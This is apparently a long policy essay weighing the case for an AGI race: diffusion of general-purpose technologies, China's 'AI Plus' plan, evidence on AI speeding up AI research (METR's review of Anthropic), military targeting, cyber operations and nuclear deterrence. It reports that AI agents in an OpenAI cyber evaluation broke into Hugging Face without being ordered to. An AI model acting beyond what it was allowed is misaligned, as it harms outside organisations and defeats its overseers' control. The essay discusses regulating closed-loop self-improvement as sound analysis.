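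Governments can also adopt AI themselves, but moving quickly is risky. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the ways the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, used AI were dubious. But people already ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare because public agencies offer nothing comparable. Officials who wait too long effectively leave that service to private companies, which are less accountable for it.

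These policies have a political weakness. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Daniel Drezner complains that Ding's book lacks politics and asks politicians to plan over decades, when they have little incentive to look that far ahead. Ding accepts part of this, noting that a policy of dominating one industry has a small group of winners who will lobby for it, while the benefits of wide adoption are spread thinly over everybody. That may help to explain why it is easier to win support in Congress for a race than for a community college programme.

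### China's "AI Plus" programme

China is promoting AI adoption on a very large scale. Its government announced the "AI Plus" initiative in March 2024, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a detailed plan in August 2025. The plan covers fields including science, industry, consumer services and public administration. It aims for AI agents and other new AI devices and applications to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

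The early results are mostly counts of users. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, reported 249 million users of generative AI in December 2024, 515 million in June 2025 and 602 million in December 2025. The sharpest rise came before the State Council published its plan, so the plan can't have caused it. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot early in 2025 is a likelier cause. The users are also mostly individuals trying a service, and American surveys have shown that such use reveals little about whether firms have reorganised.

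The penetration targets have a similar weakness. Victor Seow, a historian in the roundtable, warns that technical systems that look coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice and easily overstated. He also asks by whose standards a state decides that people have taken up a technology. Local officials with a 70 percent target have a reason to count adoption loosely. Rising output per worker at ordinary Chinese firms, or a narrower gap in AI-written code, would be better evidence of adoption.

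"AI Plus" is also a test of Ding's theory. He attributes American success partly to decentralisation, and contrasts it with China's attempt to introduce an AI degree across its university system, which he compares to Japan's central control of software teaching. If central direction gives China wider productive use of AI than the United States, Ding will have been wrong about which country is better at spreading the technology, even if he is right that its spread matters.

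### Does the theory apply to AI?

Drezner's main objection is that the theory works only in hindsight. Economists can see today that machine tools mattered more than chemicals, but a government in 1880 could not have known it. Similarly, 25 years ago some people expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. Ding answers that patents give early clues. Machine-learning patents receive citations from a wider range of fields than biotechnology patents do, which suggests that machine learning has more uses. The objection matters less in the dispute over an AGI race, since both sides already expect AI to affect most of the economy.

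Wei and Solingen raise a related problem about education. Ding does not specify in advance what makes a training system effective, and the form of training has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. He could therefore conclude that a country trained its engineers well just because its technology spread. Ding concedes that he has not identified the precise arrangements, but says that training has kept the same function of broadening and standardising the knowledge that firms need.

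All the technologies Ding studied spread slowly, and there is no known case of two great powers competing over one that spread in a year or two. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be unique because it could drive its own diffusion. Ding's cases cannot settle that question. They are good evidence about what happens while people do the reorganising that a new technology requires, but race advocates expect that people will eventually no longer do this work.

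Ding's cases also include no clear example of a state that led in the decisive general-purpose technology but fell behind because it adopted it slowly, which is what a critic of racing most needs to show. Japan led in electronics and semiconductor components, but Ding treats the computer as the decisive technology. Chemicals come closest, since Germany made the discoveries and American firms applied basic chemical processes across more industries. But Ding argues that machine tools did the most for American productivity.

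Frontier leadership and wide adoption may also support each other. Wei and Solingen note that countries with early monopolies might be better at diffusion too, though they think Japan is evidence against this. In AI, the United States currently has both. Companies that adopt AI pay the laboratories, which spend the money on better models, and leading laboratories can send engineers to help nearby customers. Policies that promote adoption would then help finance the race their supporters want to avoid. A government could still prefer these policies, because training and legal clarity would be worth having whether or not its companies kept the lead.

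## AI that speeds up AI research

A laboratory that automated its own research would avoid most of the delays that slow AI's spread through the economy, and it could get far ahead of its rivals without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt AI. This is the strongest objection to the normal-technology view, and the evidence for it grew considerably during 2026.

The idea is much older than language models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces it to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked with Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

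### A simple model of the loop

Recursive self-improvement can speed up or fade out, depending on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI can do more research, but improvements also become harder to find because researchers tend to use up the easy ideas first.

Let A be the level of a laboratory's software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The percentage growth rate of A is then:

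growth rate = k × A^(1 − 1/r)

Here k is a constant and r, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The 1 in the exponent represents the AI workforce, which grows in proportion to A. The −1/r represents rising difficulty, since each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.

If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it, so it takes about 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even with twice as many researchers. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

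| Returns to research | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time until software is 32 times better |
|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
| r = 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| r = 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

The trend in the top row could not continue to its end in practice, because software would become infinitely good in month 41. At some point r would have to fall as researchers ran out of improvements to find. People who expect an explosion think software would improve a great deal before then.

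The value of r also determines how much a head start helps. Suppose a rival laboratory starts an identical loop four months after the leader and cannot copy the leader's methods. If r is 2, the leader's software is 1.2 times as good as the rival's when the rival starts, and 3.3 times as good by month 36. If r is 1, the ratio stays at about 1.3. If r is 0.5, it shrinks from 1.3 to 1.1 by month 36. The rival eventually gets the same acceleration, but when returns are high, the gap widens in the meantime. Even then, the rival could do as much AI work with its worse software if it had 3.3 times as many chips.

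### Chips and experiment time

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips and time. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, with the same chips, multiplies research output by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. If each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research, then each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2^s times as long as the last. When r is 2 and s is one half, this ratio is 1, so progress doesn't accelerate. It accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1.

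The size of s depends on what the extra researchers can do. They can design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make code run faster, which frees chips for more tests. But some methods can be tested properly only in a large training run, and having a thousand more AI researchers waiting for the results does not shorten a six-week run. If research resembled the software projects that Demirer and colleagues studied, where far more code led to only slightly more releases, s would be small.

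Laboratories also keep buying chips, so their models can improve quickly even if r × s is below 1. AI researchers would then speed up progress but could not sustain the pace on their own, and progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing.

In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a fuller economic model of the loop in a post for METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its central question is also whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Outsiders cannot observe r or s inside a laboratory, so most of the evidence concerns how much work AI does there and how fast AI models are improving.

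### How much research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much its models contribute to its own research. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that, by this index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) adds that, according to the index, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so they may overstate Claude's role.

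If Claude's 26 percent share of the work took no human time and the mix of work stayed the same, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, and research would go roughly 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the work they lead themselves.

OpenAI has released figures on spending and on success. Patel reports that the heaviest 10 percent of AI users among its researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day between the start of the summer and the end of August. The increase shows how much the researchers wanted the agents, but it is little evidence of what OpenAI got in return.

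The success figures are less impressive. On tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. Naam, a futurist and novelist, calculates from the same data that the models could do research tasks that take about 15 minutes with 80 percent reliability. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks with the same reliability. Benchmark trends imply about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as the 15 minutes Naam calculated from OpenAI's own research.

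Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but infers from the gap that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He also notes that the July figure was about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year. Researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the models improved, which would hide some progress. The data also end before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

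The volume of code suggests a larger gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to that figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's total output. He states that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

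His result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when agents write most of it. The discussion of Kwa's post also shows how much depends on work other than coding. If that work took half of a researcher's time and research needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that researchers are writing much more code relative to everything else they do. They may be testing more ideas. One commenter who has done this in product development says that his team finds good ideas about as often as before but can check them with less effort.

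### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to internal data on training, chips and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

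METR started with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Using this and the evidence from inside the company, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

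They are confident that Anthropic did not achieve this by expanding its training compute faster than before. Infobae reports that they attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI has multiplied that by about 1.7. The work that Claude leads could not explain an effect this large. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

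The estimate surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. The early 2026 post *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 times, but engineering is only one part of the work that improves a model.

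#### How far to trust the estimate

The index covers tasks with answers that a computer can check. Salvaggio explains that developers now train models on tasks of this kind through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each answer and training favours whatever produced a correct one. If a company got better at this training, its models' scores on the index would rise quickly, even if the models improved much more slowly at choosing research questions. METR lists the same bias among the limits of its own work.

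The baseline may also be too low. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improve about two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models arrived partway through METR's baseline period, so the baseline mixes the slower trend with the faster one. The shift to these models could account for some of the 1.9 even if AI did nothing to speed up research. METR thinks much of the acceleration in late 2025 had causes other than AI.

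The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the recent data include models codenamed Model 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest of these, was 1.7. The acceleration is less obvious in the released models alone, and Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at those could have argued that Mythos was a single jump on an unchanged trend.

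Anthropic employees reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. The gap between 12 and 2 could arise because people are bad at estimating their own productivity, or because experiments and chips limit the company as a whole. The published evidence is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

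The most serious weakness is secrecy. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His worry is reasonable, but the removals leave readers relying on METR's judgement for the most important claim, which attributes the speed-up to AI.

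METR has some claim to that trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its earlier account of the risk from automated AI research, which relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In November it found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration under way.

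### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubling in the pace of research does not show that r × s is greater than 1. A laboratory that adopts a good new tool speeds up once, even if every later improvement is harder to find. If the pace kept rising with each generation of models, after allowing for extra chips and staff, that would be evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

METR looked for reasons why this could not happen. Its researchers saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data or chips would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and no strongly diminishing returns. They were not confident in their view of the bottlenecks, because it had changed several times as they received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Mowshowitz goes much further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

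Naam reached the opposite view in September, before METR published its findings. He estimates that the loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He distinguishes three things: ordinary productivity gains, AI that does more and more of the research while each improvement gets harder to find, and a runaway loop, which would require increasing returns. He sees real progress on productivity and on powerful models that help train smaller ones. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

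Naam's estimate relies on public data about returns to research, and he says that the data are poor and that he could be wrong. METR's finding of a larger effect than most people expected probably makes the shortfall smaller. It does not eliminate the shortfall, because a year of fast progress at one company is little evidence of how quickly good ideas run out.

### The companies' own ratings

The two leading American laboratories have each set thresholds for AI that speeds up their research, and in November 2026 they rated their latest models differently. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on two new models. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High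 AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the same ratings. OpenAI calls Astra the first model meeting this threshold that it is deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model reached High if it helped each OpenAI researcher about as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. The company reserved a higher level, Critical, for fully automated AI research or a sustained fivefold speed-up. By those definitions, Astra's High rating is a claim that it gives researchers useful help, not that it can do AI research on its own.

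Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz objects that METR had estimated a speed-up factor of about 1.9 only days before. METR's figure includes a newer internal model, and Mythos 5.2 is a variant of that model's predecessor, but he considers the two close in ability. Anthropic seems to regard the threshold as near. In its amended stock market filing, which Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

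A company about to sell shares has some reason to advertise rapid progress, but also a legal reason to disclose risks and a commercial reason to avoid triggering its own safety rules. Because these incentives conflict, it is hard to say which way the ratings might be biased. The ratings do show that both companies now treat the acceleration of their research as a present risk.

### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

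Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast on AI, would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November he expected it by 2030 and thought it possible as early as 2027. He believes AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks automated research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would soon match the best human experts in every field. Rendall and colleagues would call that AGI, since they reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

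Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. In 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, and in 2026 OpenAI reported that a model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a problem of this difficulty without being able to do either.

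Patel thinks AI's ability to persistently try combinations of known ideas will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a list of settled conjectures is worth less to them than a new concept such as group theory. AI laboratories mostly want to know whether a training recipe works, and deep learning has advanced for over a decade without much new theory. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a useful way to pass information along a sequence.

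The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking answers. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so an AI can try and discard a huge number of them. Checking a new training recipe means training a model, sometimes a large one, so the number of chips limits how many recipes a laboratory can try. The transformer example also benefits from hindsight, because in 2015 the transformer would have been one of many plausible combinations, and an AI would have had to test the others too. Patel's argument would be stronger if small experiments reliably predicted what works at scale, or if AI became much better than people at guessing which experiments were worth running.

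Salvaggio doubts that AI can choose its own experiments. He cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the authors rejected their work in both cases. The agents did not take feedback well or notice when an approach had failed and they should start again. Salvaggio says they "failed spectacularly", which is a strong verdict on two cases. The study is still relevant to Patel's argument, because the agents failed at the part of research that his analogy with mathematics leaves out.

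Someone could accept all this and still expect rapid progress. At Anthropic, people divide open-ended research into well-defined tasks, and AI does more and more of them. If METR is right, that arrangement has already doubled the pace. Patel's argument also requires AI to take over dividing up the research, and there is much less evidence that this will happen soon.

### Narayanan's replies

Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, that the normal-technology framework is the right way to think about AI's effects "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of one. He said that people should take the possibility seriously, but that he was not very worried about it. He also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone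 out of work. He expects AI to amplify what people can do, and ended with a vision of people and AI reaching "co-superintelligence" together.

In a note of September 2026 he separated four things: delegating tasks to AI, automating research, faster progress, and an explosion in capability. The distinctions are useful because the evidence differs for each. Delegation is now routine at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has shown AI doing sustained research without people. METR's report is good evidence of faster progress at one company, though part of that evidence is hidden. There is no direct evidence of an explosion in capability. The 26 percent figure does not prove that takeoff has begun.

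Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace of progress while people still directed the work, so a laboratory could gain a substantial lead without fully automating its research. If the leader moves twice as fast and its rivals have not sped up, a four-month head start amounts to eight months of progress at the old rate, even with r below 1.

#### How far the claim has narrowed

The keynote's condition is a concession to the argument for an AGI race, which begins with the claim that AI research will produce a sudden jump. A forecast that assumes no jump is not evidence against one, so critics of racing now have to argue separately that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research is weak, as Naam does. The forecast is still a reply to people who expect ordinary model improvements to change the economy within a year or two.

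The 2025 essay had already allowed for recursive self-improvement, so this is less of a retreat than it sounds. But the essay expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, and a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is hard to call gradual, even allowing for the way Anthropic rated the work. The cost of computing, one of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor named, may well remain a constraint. Another, researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, could ease if Patel is right that AI is unusually good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

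Narayanan's point about jobs holds even if AI capabilities jump, because many steps still lie between a gain in capability and its effect on society. It is a weaker reply to the argument for an AGI race, since a state seeking an advantage over a rival might need only a few laboratories and agencies to use the new system.

The policy has changed more than the forecast. The September note named closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, as a target for regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor favoured rules on particular uses in 2025, but a rule against closing the loop would regulate how a company develops its models before anyone outside has used them. That is much closer to what people who fear a rapid takeoff have asked for. It is also in tension with the essay's prediction that people could keep control without drastic policy, though a narrow rule on one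 practice may not count as drastic.

Such a rule would need a definition of when the loop closes, and inspectors who could recognise when that happens. METR's experience suggests this would be difficult. Its staff spent 11 weeks inside one cooperative company, changed their minds several times about what was limiting its research, and could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded them. A regulator with legal powers could demand more, but it would also have to monitor companies that had not invited it in, and it could not reach laboratories in China.

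## Military and cyber uses that need no economy-wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will take decades to spread through the economy has little bearing on a state that needs only its air force, its intelligence agencies and a few contractors to adopt it. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that they thought required deeper analysis. That is reasonable in an essay on the economy and society, but the argument for an AGI race is largely about military power, so Narayanan and Kapoor leave much of it unanswered.

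In May 2026, in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well societies prepare. The concession applies most clearly to criminals and terrorists. A state that wants to defeat another state has to do more than cause harm, and much of that further work depends on its own large organisations.

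### Armed forces are organisations too

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities in the Biden administration's Department of Defense, developed adoption-capacity theory to explain who benefits from military innovations. In this theory, how quickly an armed force adopts an innovation depends on its cost and how much the force must reorganise to use it at scale. A cheap innovation that fits into existing units should spread quickly, including to rivals. An expensive one that requires new units, training and careers should stay with a few states, and even they will need a long time to adopt it.

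The uses of AI that a leading state could field within months are mostly ones its rivals could field soon afterwards, and the uses that few rivals could copy would take the leader a long time to adopt too. The race argument therefore needs an exception, a weapon that is hard to obtain but easy to use. The atomic bomb came close, because it took an enormous effort to build but the United States could drop it from a type of bomber it already flew. An AI that could reorganise an army by itself would be another exception.

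Horowitz does not expect a single breakthrough of this kind. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Schneider asked him in 2025 what test would convince him that AI was the next stealth bomber or nuclear weapon. Horowitz said this was the wrong way to think about a general-purpose technology. He said AI might keep improving without any one moment when a state "gets" AGI, and that governments do not automatically adopt what companies invent. He worries that American companies will lead in breakthroughs while their government is slow to adopt them, and that China might make the same advances later but adopt them faster.

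Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) applies Horowitz's theory and Ding's work to the American armed forces. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes eight barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight. His best example comes from his own service. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle, so some units went to war without it. The Army kept the programme going until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

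### How quickly armies have fielded new systems

Steckler's other cases show how much the pace varies. The F-16, though not an AI system, shows how long a military can take to absorb a proven weapon during a war.

| System | What the time measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanned systems in Ukraine | Testing and approval | One to two years before 2022, now as little as two weeks |
| LUCAS, an American attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed | Contract to combat | Under a year |
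| F-16 fighters for Ukraine | American agreement to first delivery | 15 months, then several more before they had much effect |
| Replicator, an American plan for thousands of autonomous systems | Announcement to deadline | About two years, by which time it had delivered only hundreds |
| Fire Scout, an American unmanned helicopter | Contract to clearance for operations | Seven years |

The weapons adopted quickly are cheap and expendable. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong with one, his unit stops using it. Ukraine was also fighting for survival, and Steckler thinks a total war against a country like China would remove most of the barriers to adoption in the United States too, though not all the industrial and technical ones. This might also happen too late, because American factories would still need alternatives to Chinese drone parts, and the armed forces would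 have to rewrite their doctrine and training.

One narrow use of AI has spread very quickly in Ukraine. A pilot selects a target, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, said in Schneider's interview that average pilots hit their targets 15 to 20 percent of the time, but more than 80 percent of the time with this guidance, after perhaps half an hour of training. Steckler cites a study with similar figures, though it found that the strikes were still not very precise. One Ukrainian company sells the guidance module for $300. Analysts have found the same American processors in Russian and Ukrainian drones, so the technology has not stayed with one side, as Horowitz's theory would predict for an innovation this cheap and easy to use.

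#### Targeting in the war on Iran

Software should be quicker to adopt than weapons because it doesn't require building factories. The main American example is Maven, a targeting system supplied by Palantir. According to an official whom Steckler cites, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before it used image recognition, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Maven included Anthropic's Claude. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that American commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war on Iran. That was more than twice the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

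This is good evidence that a single military command can use a frontier model in a real war. But American forces made about 13,000 strikes in the first 38 days, and at 5,000 targets a day Maven could have processed that many in under three days. Something else therefore limited the number of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time commanders took to approve strikes, or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

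Steckler adds that faster targeting brought no strategic success, and compares the campaign to Vietnam, where the number of bombs dropped was a notoriously poor measure of progress. One war is not enough evidence to conclude that AI targeting never decides the outcome. But the United States had a large advantage over Iran before it used any AI, so a decisive effect should have been easier to achieve against Iran than against China.

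Greater speed may also have reduced accuracy. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven may have improved a great deal since then, but Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has no independent way to find out.

#### Orders and capacity

The Pentagon now requires its units to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it lacks the engineers, computing power and evaluators to do this well. Certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, during which the developer may update the model several times. The department also missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Distrust is another obstacle. A defence official told Steckler that during the 2024 fighting with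 Yemen's Houthi militants, a warship captain delayed installing an AI software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

Rivals could exploit these delays. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, argues that the American gap in military AI is institutional rather than technological, and that scarcity pushes adversaries towards choices that make their weapons more lethal. Clark, Patt and Crone think a lasting advantage comes from producing the next adaptation before the enemy can respond to the last one, since a countermeasure can quickly undo any single improvement. If they are right, a state gains less from having a powerful model first than from being able to keep changing how it fights. An AI that designed those changes would also help, if commanders were willing to act on its advice.

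Even advocates of moving first accept some of this. An article in War on the Rocks argues for using AI agents to steer sensors and track enemy movements under human oversight. According to the article, the United States could gain a first-mover advantage, but only if it also abandons outdated ways of fighting.

These examples involve AI that is much weaker than the systems race advocates have in mind. Horowitz allows that if AGI were like having 10,000 tireless Einsteins, it could produce breakthroughs in stealth materials, batteries for directed-energy weapons, or ways of finding submarines. Nobody can predict which of these would come, or when. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote one of the Perry World House and RAND papers, argues that a brilliant design for a drone swarm would still need factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree.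 An army would then have to learn to use it. He therefore thinks the most important military benefit of AGI may go to whichever state uses it to make its defence industry far more efficient, which would require more than a few organisations to change.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because an intelligence agency with a good model, computers and a small staff could attack a foreign network without building a weapon or retraining an army.

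AI models seem to be gaining advanced cyber capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the 2025 version of the company's rules, a model qualified if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers, though OpenAI had not ordered the attack.

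The attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can harm a real organisation. It is weaker evidence that a state could use such agents to gain an advantage, because a state needs its weapons to hit the targets it chooses and to stop when told. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated network attack of 32 steps. Completing every step would show that a model could carry out a long intrusion, but not that it could do so against a rival government's defenders, who would be looking for the intruder and changing their systems.

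Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argues in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the first state to gain AI cyber capabilities could secure its own systems before others attacked them. It could also plant exploits in its opponents' software, which would deter them from attacking. He calls this a "huge advantage" and thinks the American establishment is too passive about it.

The two halves of his plan need different amounts of adoption. One agency could plant the exploits, but securing a country's own systems would involve power companies, hospitals, local governments and thousands of suppliers, many of which run old software and have few security staff. AI can help them find the flaws, but each organisation still has to install the fixes without breaking something. A state that had only planted the exploits could hurt its rival badly and still be open to retaliation.

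Horowitz also doubts that attacking is so easy. He told Schneider that people tend to overestimate "magic cyber weapons" that can break into any network at once, and pointed out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was very hard to achieve. He said this in 2025, and OpenAI's assessment of Astra has since weakened the argument that breaking in is difficult. He also said that attackers and defenders are constantly testing well-protected networks. A planted exploit may therefore not last, and a state that feared losing its access might be tempted to use the exploit early in a crisis.

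Fearon thinks that if both sides had penetrated each other's military systems, war might become slightly less likely, because neither could trust its own complex operations to work. A one-sided advantage would be more dangerous. If AGI let one state remove every intrusion from its own networks while disabling its rival's command, communications and targeting systems, he thinks this advantage could greatly strengthen that state's conventional forces, at least in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic. If so, it is the clearest way for a small group of organisations to turn an AI lead into a military one.

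### Nuclear weapons and decisive advantage

A cyberattack that helped one side win a battle would not give it a decisive advantage if the loser could still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon mainly argues that AGI is unlikely to change this. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade. He compares conventional war to wrestling, where the stronger side can usually throw the weaker. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. An AI-driven economic boom would therefore not let a state conquer a nuclear rival.

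To escape this situation, a state would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. Rendall and colleagues discuss analysts who fear that AI could make one of these possible, by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence leakproof. Fearon replies that a first strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to work together, with no chance of a realistic test. The defender could also add decoys, hide weapons or move them.

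Destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons is hard even when each strike is very likely to succeed. Suppose the rival keeps its weapons at 100 sites, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If AI raised the chance for each site to 99.9 percent, the probability would rise to about 90 percent, leaving about a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survives. Few leaders would start a war on those odds, particularly since they could not be sure the 99.9 percent estimate was right.

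This calculation fails if one attack could disable everything at once, for instance through the rival's nuclear command system. Fearon answers that states already keep much of these systems off outside networks and could isolate them further. Any loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival recovered. He admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but he considers such abilities fanciful. He adds that if AGI did have almost unlimited powers, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

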